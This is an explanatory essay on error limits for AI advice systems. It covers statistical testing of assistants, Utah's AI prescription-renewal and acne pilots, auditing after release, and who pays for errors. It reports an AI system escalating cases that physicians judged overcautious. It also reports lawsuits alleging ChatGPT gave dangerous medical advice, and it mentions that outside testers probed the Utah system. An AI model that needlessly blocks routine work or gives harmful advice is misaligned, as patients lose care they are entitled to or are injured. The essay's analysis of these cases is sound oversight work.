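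Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a uniform threshold could not work, because the Act covers so many different uses. Galisai (2026) proposes general standards for the process and a separate profile for each sector containing the thresholds. A profile for medical advice could set separate limits for chest pain and medicine doses. The doctors and patients who helped write it could argue about how many needless hospital visits are acceptable to prevent one missed heart attack, a question that a provider can settle by itself under the present rules.

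## Testing whether an assistant meets its threshold

An assistant that makes no errors in 100 test cases may still be wrong 3% of the time. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, testers look for the value of *p* that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

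(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the upper limit is very close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table gives this limit, at 95% confidence, for several sample sizes, and shows how much it rises if testers find one error or three.

| Cases tested | No errors | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.62% |
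| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | 0.026% |

Testers need about 30,000 cases without an error to show that an error rate is below one in 10,000. For a limit of one serious error in 100,000 answers, they would need 300,000 answers without a serious error. If doctors spent ten minutes checking each answer, the review would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 30 doctors. Few developers would pay for that before release, so evidence about the rarest serious errors has to come mostly from ordinary use.

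Only cases in which the assistant could have made the error count towards *n*. If it may miss at most 16% of chest pain emergencies, for example, patients with indigestion don't count. An assistant could show that it meets this limit by handling 18 emergencies without a miss, but one that misses 10% on average would do so only 15% of the time, so it would usually fail despite being within the limit. A fairer test would use 200 emergencies and allow up to 23 misses, which the same assistant would pass about four times in five. If one chest pain conversation in 20 is an emergency, testers would have to draw about 4,000 conversations at random to find 200 emergencies.

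Repeated attempts also make a test easier to pass. Suppose the limit is a 1% error rate and passing requires answering 300 cases without an error. A version with a true error rate of exactly 1% would pass about 5% of the time, but a developer who submitted ten such versions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. The IRS lets developers retest tax software until it passes. A regulator that did the same for assistants would need to use new cases each time and require a longer run without errors after each failure.

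### What a clean record can hide

The rule of three works only if the test cases resemble the ones the assistant will face. A random sample of users will resemble them on average, but it can easily leave out something rare. Suppose a program that renews prescriptions always mishandles one drug, which accounts for one renewal in 500. The chance that none of the first 250 patients asks for that drug is 61%. The program would then show no errors in those 250 cases, but would still mishandle the drug for every later patient who takes it.

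Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true error rate of 2.4%, twice the figure in the table. Testers can measure how many they miss by planting errors, as a supervisor might with pharmacy technicians. They can also ask some reviewers to reach their own decision before they see the assistant's advice, since doctors who see it first may go along with it.

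An update partway through the test can make the earlier cases nearly useless as evidence. Suppose an assistant handles 200 cases without an error, the developer changes the model, and the new version handles another 50 without an error. Only those 50 are direct evidence about the new version, and they don't rule out an error rate of 6%. The first 200 would still count if the change couldn't have affected them, but that is difficult to establish for a language model.

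### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying staged release, in which doctors review a system's work less closely as it builds up a record. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily adjust state rules to let a company try out an AI product. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic began renewing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners.

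The contract is public as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system checks a national pharmacy database for newer prescriptions and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

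For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases every quarter and a review of the whole system every year.

Press reports describe looser or tighter checks than these. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category and 10% after that. The contract's drug list has at least nine categories, so doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals before the rate dropped to 10%. This would test blood thinner renewals much better than a review of 250 patients in total, which might include only a few of them.

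The contract lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass mark. In the first phase, the measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, how satisfied patients are, and how quickly they get their renewals. A high approval rate could mean the system handles requests well or approves too many.

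The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) requires "consistent safety" before the pilot's second phase can begin, and allows officials to cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met". The benchmarks have no numbers, so officials will have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

The state had some reason to wait before setting a limit, because nobody seems to have known how often two physicians agree about a renewal. A figure chosen in 2025 would have been a guess. But the first phase can supply that information, and the state could set a limit before the second phase, when the system's mistakes will start to reach patients. Even if the first 250 patients produced no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, and 12 of the next 1,000 patients could then receive a wrong renewal before a physician reviewed it. That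 rate may be tolerable for hay fever tablets, but probably not for blood thinners.

The evidence from before the launch was also thin. Doctronic's proposal relied on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan 99.2% of the time. The company reported no clinical hallucinations, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Results from urgent care are also a poor guide to how well the AI renews a drug that someone has taken for years. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania quoted in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

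### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a recent lab result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those escalations overcautious.

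At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals in 1,000 requests, including about 65 that the first physician was not ready to approve. It would escalate the other 280, including about 87 that the physician thought did not need it. An unwarranted renewal is equivalent to a miss, and an unnecessary escalation is a false alarm. The state's AI office welcomed the caution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

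Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher agreement figure of 97%, which counts every renewal that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information. This count is generous, because second physicians would probably have questioned some of the 91% that the first physician approved if they had reviewed those too.

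The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Agreement between physicians is a sensible benchmark, but these physicians were working from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask a patient on blood thinners about unusual bruising, two physicians reading the same record could make the same mistake.

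The published accounts don't give the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If 91% means 91 renewals out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 95%. If it means 910 out of 1,000, the interval is 89% to 93%.

The pilot's slow progress suggests that the number is low. In January 2026, just after the launch, a founder of Doctronic told Fortune that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year. In about August 2026, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, which the contract defines as the first 250 patients. Either fewer than 250 patients had used the system or the state had prolonged the phase. The 12-month contract dates from October 2025 and can be extended once, so the pilot would need an extension to continue past October 2026.

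About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded the disagreements between the AI and physicians and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". These results are reassuring about the AI and a physician together, but they don't show what would have happened without the physician. Some harms would also take longer than three months to appear.

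Outside testers had meanwhile tried to make the system misbehave and found some potential vulnerabilities. The office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. Such testing can uncover faults that a random sample would miss, but it can't show how often they occur.

### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment.

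The state refused the next day, replying that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It invited the board to examine the results. The physician's review is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it can't justify the second, when renewals will go out before anyone reviews them. The American College of Physicians objected to that later phase, saying it was concerned by any plan to let an AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

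Two weeks after the board's letter, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued for the later phases in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics wanted the AI to have access to patients' full medical records. The office pointed out that many professionals who renew prescriptions don't have them either. Telehealth doctors often have no earlier records, and in an emergency a Utah pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth of a drug, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The office also cited an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 US deaths a year.

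The office admitted that the comparison was imperfect. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Full records are most useful for long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's system handles. The office also acknowledged that nobody knows how the people who choose the service differ from other patients, so the results may not apply to everyone who might use it later. It proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but not require either.

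The memorandum also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and adding regular physician visits and questions about bleeding for patients on blood thinners. These proposals followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The state has since removed at least one heart rhythm drug. A few experts reading a list of drugs had identified a risk that a review of 250 patients could easily have missed, because few of those patients would have been taking flecainide.

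Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, was more sympathetic to the pilot, crediting it with meaningful safeguards in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she also found little information about how well the system worked, no plan for an independent evaluation, and a lack of clarity about who would be responsible for injuries. Utah has since published results and commissioned an independent review, and it lists Mello among its advisers.

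Her warning about scope creep is harder to address. She observes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI in health care can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs and, eventually, new prescriptions in low-risk cases. The state's slides mention about 40 further pilot proposals. A good record with blood pressure tablets would be weak evidence about how Doctronic would perform with injectable drugs or new prescriptions.

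### Acne treatment with fewer early checks

In autumn 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue initial prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot runs until 5 October 2027. The system can prescribe only approved skin treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne or anyone under 18.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
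|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | 250 patients | 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% a month | A weekly sample |
| Highest plausible error rate after a clean first stage | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Wrong prescriptions in the second stage at that rate | 12 | 15 |
| Highest plausible error rate after two clean stages | 0.24% | 0.5% |

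The smaller first stage is reasonable if the worst likely outcome is sore skin or a few months on a cream that doesn't work. But Doctronic's patients already have a prescription from a clinician, while Nolla's system has to decide what the patient needs. If it mistook another skin disease for acne, there would be no earlier diagnosis to check it against.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If clinicians disagree with 4% in the pilot, there will be about four disagreements in the first 100 patients, and someone will have to decide whether any was an error serious enough to delay the second stage. That decision would be easier to defend if the state had published an error limit beforehand.

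### Checking the assistant after release

Once an assistant is in general use, its operator can estimate its error rate only from a random sample of conversations. Complaints and conversations about risky drugs are useful for finding errors, but they are likely to contain more errors than usual. An audit should therefore include a random sample to measure the error rate and a separate, targeted sample to find faults.

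A fixed percentage, like the 5% to 10% in Utah, is a poor way to choose the size of the random sample. The precision of the estimate depends on how many cases physicians review, and hardly at all on their share of the total. At 5%, a service with 200 renewals a month would review ten, which is almost useless, while one with 100,000 would review 5,000. To show that errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 10,000, Doctronic's physicians would have to review 30,000 renewals and find no errors. If they reviewed 5% of renewals, reaching that number would take 600,000 renewals.

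Automated review could cover far more cases, and Doctronic has promised to have a language model check every conversation. Physicians would still need to read a random sample of the conversations it passes, because the reviewing model may have the same weaknesses as the assistant. If they found no errors in 3,000 of these, the error rate among all the conversations it passes would probably be below 0.1%. A transcript doesn't show what the patient left out or what happened next, so someone should also contact a sample of patients a few weeks later.

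Incident reports are better for discovering new kinds of errors than for counting them. Doctronic must tell the state about complaints and any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but a patient with internal bleeding may go to a hospital that has never heard of the company. Pharmacists are more likely to notice something wrong. The contract requires Doctronic to label AI renewals for them, and they can send any renewal to a physician. A sudden rise in the rate of these referrals would be a useful warning, even before anyone knew the cause.

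The contract lets the state end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it has no trigger that would oblige it to act. A trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 1% and physicians audit 500 random conversations a month. An assistant exactly at the limit would average five errors a month, and a rule that suspended it at six would do so in 38% of months. Raising the trigger to ten errors would reduce that to about 3% of months, and the rule would still suspend an assistant with a 3% error rate in 93% of months. But it would miss an assistant with a 2% error rate, twice the limit, almost half the time, so the operator should also add up results over several months.

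A single serious error that testers can reproduce should be enough reason to switch off the affected part of the service. If the system renewed a blood thinner for a patient who reported bleeding, the operator could continue to renew hay fever tablets but send all blood thinner requests to physicians while it investigated. Switching off the whole service would leave some patients without their medicine, which can be dangerous too.

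Changes to the model require another test. After the first results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would reduce unnecessary escalations but might also let through cases that physicians had been right to stop. The 91% agreement rate would no longer describe the system in use. The contract provides for regular updates but doesn't appear to require Doctronic to repeat the first phase after an update. The state's slides list checks for changes in a model's performance only as part of one possible approach to future regulation.

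After an update, the operator could give the old and new versions the same 10,000 past cases and have physicians review only those on which the versions disagree, instead of repeating the full test. If they disagreed on 200, physicians would review a fiftieth of the cases. This method can't find errors that both versions make, and the past records don't contain answers to questions that the old version never asked. For a short period, a physician would therefore still need to approve the new version's decisions for new patients, especially if the developer had changed the questions it asks.

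## Who pays for the errors that remain

An assistant that barely met the 16% limit on missed chest pain emergencies would still miss 80 of the 500 emergencies among 10,000 users. Some of those 80 people would lose wages, suffer heart damage or die. Courts, regulators and companies have several ways to compensate people harmed by wrong advice. Most apply only when the adviser fell below the required standard, so the client usually bears the loss from an error that the standard tolerates.

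### Malpractice claims and no-fault schemes

In most countries, a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis has to prove that the doctor was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury. American doctors and hospitals buy insurance to cover malpractice payments. English hospitals pay into a pool run by the health service, which spends about £3 billion a year on claims.

Very few patients injured by negligence receive compensation. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 patient records from New York hospitals in 1984. Localio and colleagues reported in 1991 that 280 of these patients were injured by negligence and only eight had filed a claim, a weighted rate of 1.5%. Compensation is more reliable once a patient files a claim. Studdert and colleagues examined 1,452 closed claims in 2006 and found that 73% of claims for injuries caused by errors led to payment, compared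 with 28% of claims without an error. Lawyers, experts and administration cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

New Zealand and Sweden have paid for many medical injuries without proof of negligence since the 1970s. Levies and taxes fund the New Zealand scheme, and patients it covers generally can't sue for compensation. Missed diagnoses are harder to handle because the illness causes the harm, and someone must decide whether the doctor could have recognised it. In Sweden, the test is whether an experienced specialist would have recognised it. That is a higher standard than ordinary competence, so the scheme pays for some errors that a court would excuse.

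Fines don't directly help the injured person. Nursing homes that broke the federal rules on medication errors paid the government, and a resident harmed by a missed dose would still have had to sue for compensation.

### Financial redress and software guarantees

British clients can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about unsuitable financial advice free of charge. Firms fund the service through levies and case fees, and it can order a firm to pay more than £400,000. It usually tries to put clients in the position they would have been in with suitable advice, so a client who loses a fifth of her savings after suitable advice gets no compensation.

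An ombudsman can help only people who complain. In the British Steel case, the FCA went further and required advisers to review their old transfer files and pay for any loss, even for clients who had never complained. By the time the scheme began in 2023, rising interest rates had made a guaranteed pension cheaper to replace, so some badly advised clients received little or nothing.

Tax software companies offer a narrower promise. TurboTax pays the penalty and interest, but not the unpaid tax, if its calculation error leads to a charge from the IRS or a state. Customers must have double-checked their entries, and they must supply the official notice and apply within 30 days of the date of the first penalty notice. TaxAct's *Expert Accuracy Guarantee*, which covers calculation errors by its human experts, also leaves any unpaid tax to the customer.

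Suppose a calculation error in TurboTax understates a customer's tax by $10,000 and the IRS adds a $2,000 penalty. TurboTax would pay the penalty and the interest. The customer would pay the $10,000, which is fair because she owed it anyway. But if the error made her pay $10,000 too much, she would get no penalty notice to alert her. If she found that another method gave her a larger refund, a separate TurboTax guarantee would cover only the price of the software.

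| Remedy | What triggers payment | Who funds it | How many of those harmed are paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice claim | Negligence that caused an injury | Doctors and hospitals, usually through insurance | Very few, because most never claim |
| No-fault scheme | A qualifying medical injury | Levies, taxes or health authorities | More, though many never apply |
| Financial ombudsman | A complaint that the ombudsman upholds | The firm at fault, with the industry funding the service | Only those who complain |
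| Regulator-ordered redress | Unsuitable advice that caused a loss | The firm at fault | Most of those whose files are reviewed |
| Tax software guarantee | A penalty due to a calculation error | The software company | Only those who receive a penalty notice and apply |

Compensation doesn't seem to be the reason these professions' error rates became acceptable. Under its targeted support rules, Britain knowingly allows some suggestions that are wrong for the individual, but a customer may have no valid claim if the firm had no way of knowing their circumstances. By contrast, since the late 1980s the United States has made the many who benefit from vaccination compensate the few it injures, through a tax on each dose, whether or not anyone was careless.

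### Lawsuits over chatbot advice

Developers use their terms of service to try to leave most losses with users. In its US terms in 2025, OpenAI told users not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice, and limited its liability to $100 or the user's payments over the previous year, whichever was greater. Courts don't always enforce such limits, especially for physical injuries.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was simpler than most medical disputes because Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat and the airline's website gave the right answer.

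Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in California that July, alleges a much graver error. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, had been asking ChatGPT about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. According to the complaint, it advised him to stay in his recliner and not to treat the condition as serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. When he later asked about tenderness in his groin, it said this was probably not dangerous. Hours later he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs.

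The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* repeats a claim that this is the first known lawsuit seeking to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because two months earlier the parents of Sam Nelson, aged 19, had sued OpenAI over his fatal overdose. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026).

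Winters has saved messages, which are better evidence than a patient's memory of a conversation with a doctor. He says his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots. But he had been ill for years, and his relatives had urged him to seek medical care, so OpenAI could argue that the advice was not the main cause.

An assistant's errors may harm someone other than the user. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that she then used ChatGPT to file 21 motions and start a new lawsuit. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for the cost of dealing with these filings. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges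 Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026).

The case was still pending in October, when Kalish (2026) pointed out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Nippon Life is relying on an older Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals, rather than the state's 1917 law against corporations giving legal services. A ruling on the older law may therefore settle less about companies than it seems to.

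German courts have been readier to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems write. In May 2026, a Munich court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that readers could check them. Oxford Law Blogs describes similar reasoning from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Munich ruling protects people who are the subject of false statements, and someone who acted on bad advice would need a different legal claim.

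### The EU's rules on defective software

From 9 December 2026, users in the EU may find it easier to claim for physical injuries. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers commercial services that users get for free. As corrected by the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still govern earlier products. Because a substantial modification counts as a new product, which rules apply to a particular answer may depend on when the developer last made a major change to the model.

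A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and terms of service can't exclude liability to an injured person.

It is uncertain whether wrong advice can be a defect, because the directive excludes information from its definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a bad skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

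A developer could argue that an assistant's answer is information too. An injured user could reply that the software itself generated the answer, and that the directive keeps manufacturers liable when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. The user's argument seems better, because the newspaper's error came from its author, while an assistant's error comes from how the product works. But no court has yet had to decide the question under the new rules.

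The directive also eases the burden of proof. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the developer fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may have to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

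The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who lost a pension by following an assistant's advice would have to rely on national law.

If an assistant missed a published failure threshold, an injured user could cite that under these rules as evidence that the assistant was less safe than people could expect. Meeting the threshold would not by itself protect the developer, because the directive sets no permitted error rate.

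### New York's bill and Utah's contract

In the United States, AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* counts nearly 100 state measures on chatbots and three federal proposals that lawmakers advanced in 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) is one of the most relevant to wrong advice. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, it would let users sue a chatbot's operator for actual losses from substantive advice that only a licensed professional may give. The operator could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. A developer that only licensed its model to the operator would not be liable, so a hospital that ran a chatbot could have to pay for an error in a model it had no part in building.

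The bill has not passed. It reached its third reading in the Senate in March 2026, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went to the Rules Committee on 5 June. Unless it passes before the end of the year, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the state's bill would leave courts to guess where lawful information ends and professional practice begins. The bill would also be stricter with chatbots than malpractice law is with doctors, since an operator could owe damages even for advice that a careful doctor might have given. The safest course for operators would be to have their chatbots refuse such questions, which would not help people who have no doctor or lawyer.

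In a Utah pilot, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing agency agreed by contract not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI renew prescriptions, or against a clinician whose only involvement is being the named prescriber. The contract preserves injured patients' legal remedies against Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against the two agencies that arise from the pilot.

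That preserves the right to sue but doesn't determine who would win. A court would have to decide what standard of care applies to software and whether the AI's renewal caused the injury. It might also have to decide whether Doctronic's terms protect it, since *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that they disclaim liability for the system. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance covering the AI, so there should be money to pay patients who win their claims.

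### Could liability replace a threshold?

If developers had to pay for all the harm their assistants caused, regulators might not need to set a failure threshold. Each developer would compare the cost of an improvement with the payments it would avoid, and developers know their products better than regulators do. But as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984, liability gives a company too little incentive to take care when it can't pay in full or when the people it harms are unlikely to sue.

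The problem is clearest when each user loses only a small amount. Suppose an assistant's error about a tax credit costs 250,000 users $40 each, and the developer could have prevented it for $1 million. The total loss is $10 million, so the developer should have spent the money. But if the developer ends up compensating users for only 2% of that loss, it pays $200,000 and saves money by not preventing the error. A class action could combine the claims, but OpenAI's US terms in 2025 generally required individual arbitration.

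Many of those users would also never learn that they had missed a credit. Winters discovered within hours that something was badly wrong, but a saver may not notice poor pension advice for 30 years.

Even someone who knows about the error may be unable to prove what it caused. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor negligently failed to refer a man with a lump that turned out to be cancer. The delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation because he would probably not have survived ten years even with a prompt referral.

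The same rule can make a developer pay too much or too little. If *u* is the death rate without prompt treatment and *t* the rate with it, the share of deaths that treatment would have prevented is

(*u* − *t*) / *u*

Suppose an assistant misses emergencies in 100 people, and 15 of them die. If prompt treatment would have reduced the deaths to five, the errors caused ten of the 15 deaths, or 67%. Each family can then show that the error probably caused the death, so the developer pays for all 15. If treatment would have reduced the deaths only to nine, the errors caused six, or 40%, and the developer pays for none because no family can show that the error was the probable cause. Some American states avoid both results by awarding damages for a lost chance of survival.

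Liability would also do little to reduce false alarms, because hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary trip to hospital, whereas a threshold can limit both kinds of error.

Lawsuits are more useful for rare, serious errors, which pre-release tests are too small to rule out. An injured user has a strong reason to investigate one bad answer, and a court can make the company hand over records that a tester would never see. For common errors with small losses, the British Steel reviews are a better precedent. A regulator could order a developer to search its stored conversations for a known error, then warn and compensate the users who received it. This would reach people who did not know they were misadvised, but it would miss deleted conversations and require someone to search private ones.

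A no-fault fund like the one for vaccine injuries could cover serious injuries without a trial. Suppose people ask an assistant ten million chest pain questions a year and it makes 100 serious errors, or one per 100,000 answers. If 20 of those errors injured someone and the average payment was $250,000, the fund would need $5 million a year, or 50 cents a question, before administrative costs. The fund would still have to decide which injuries the assistant had caused. The developer would also have little reason to reduce those injuries unless its contribution rose with its error rate.
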